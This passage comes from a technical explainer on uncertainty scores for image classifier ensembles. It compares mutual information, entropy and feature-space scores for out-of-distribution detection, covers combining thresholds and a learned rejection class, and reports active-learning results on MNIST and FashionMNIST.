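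4. **Keep MI if it catches different inputs.** The likeliest case is an OOD input about which the members are confident but contradict each other. If ambiguous ID inputs are common and cause most of entropy's false alarms, MI may work better in place of entropy than beside it.
5. **Add a feature-space score if the members agree.** OOD inputs with both low average entropy and low MI need a score that doesn't depend on the predictions. If the feature-space score misses them too, the remaining option is a separate model of the inputs.

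Using two scores together requires new thresholds. If each score flags 5% of ID inputs and the system rejects any input that either flags, it may reject up to 10% of them. Bomatter and colleagues avoid this when combining their two noise tests, and the same method works for MI and a feature-space score. Their method replaces each score with the fraction of held-out ID inputs that score lower, takes the larger fraction, and sets the final threshold on a separate set of ID inputs. The user should then check whether the pair catches more OOD inputs than the better score alone at the same false-alarm rate.

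A fixed threshold also ignores how sure the classifier is about its answer. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz replace it with an extra class for rejected inputs:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(f_1/T, \dots, f_K/T, \tau(u(x))\bigr)$$

Here $u(x)$ is the uncertainty score and $\tau$ is a learned function that puts it on the same scale as the logits. To learn $\tau$, they take held-out ID inputs, relabel the 5% with the highest $u(x)$ as belonging to the extra class, and train on the result. A very confident classification can then outweigh a moderately high uncertainty score. They report better results than with a fixed threshold on a range of ImageNet benchmarks. But the relabelling relies on $u(x)$, so the method can't correct $u(x)$ when it is low for OOD inputs.

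Choosing which data to label is a different task, because MI estimates how much the model would learn from a label. Schweighofer and colleagues tested MI for this with ensembles of five small networks. On MNIST, they started with 20 labelled images and added five at a time. MI was the best of the disagreement scores and the pairwise divergence was among the worst, so the better score for one task may be worse for another. Total entropy did as well as MI, and random choice beat both until there were about 100 labels. On FashionMNIST, starting from 1,000 labelled images, total entropy and average entropy both beat MI.

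MI is most useful for choosing which inputs to label when many of the unlabelled inputs are ambiguous. Selecting by entropy then uses labels on images that would stay ambiguous however much data was collected, as in the Dirty-MNIST experiment. If the unlabelled data may also contain inputs from unknown classes, a feature-space score can remove some of them first, so that people do not waste time on images that fit none of the available labels.
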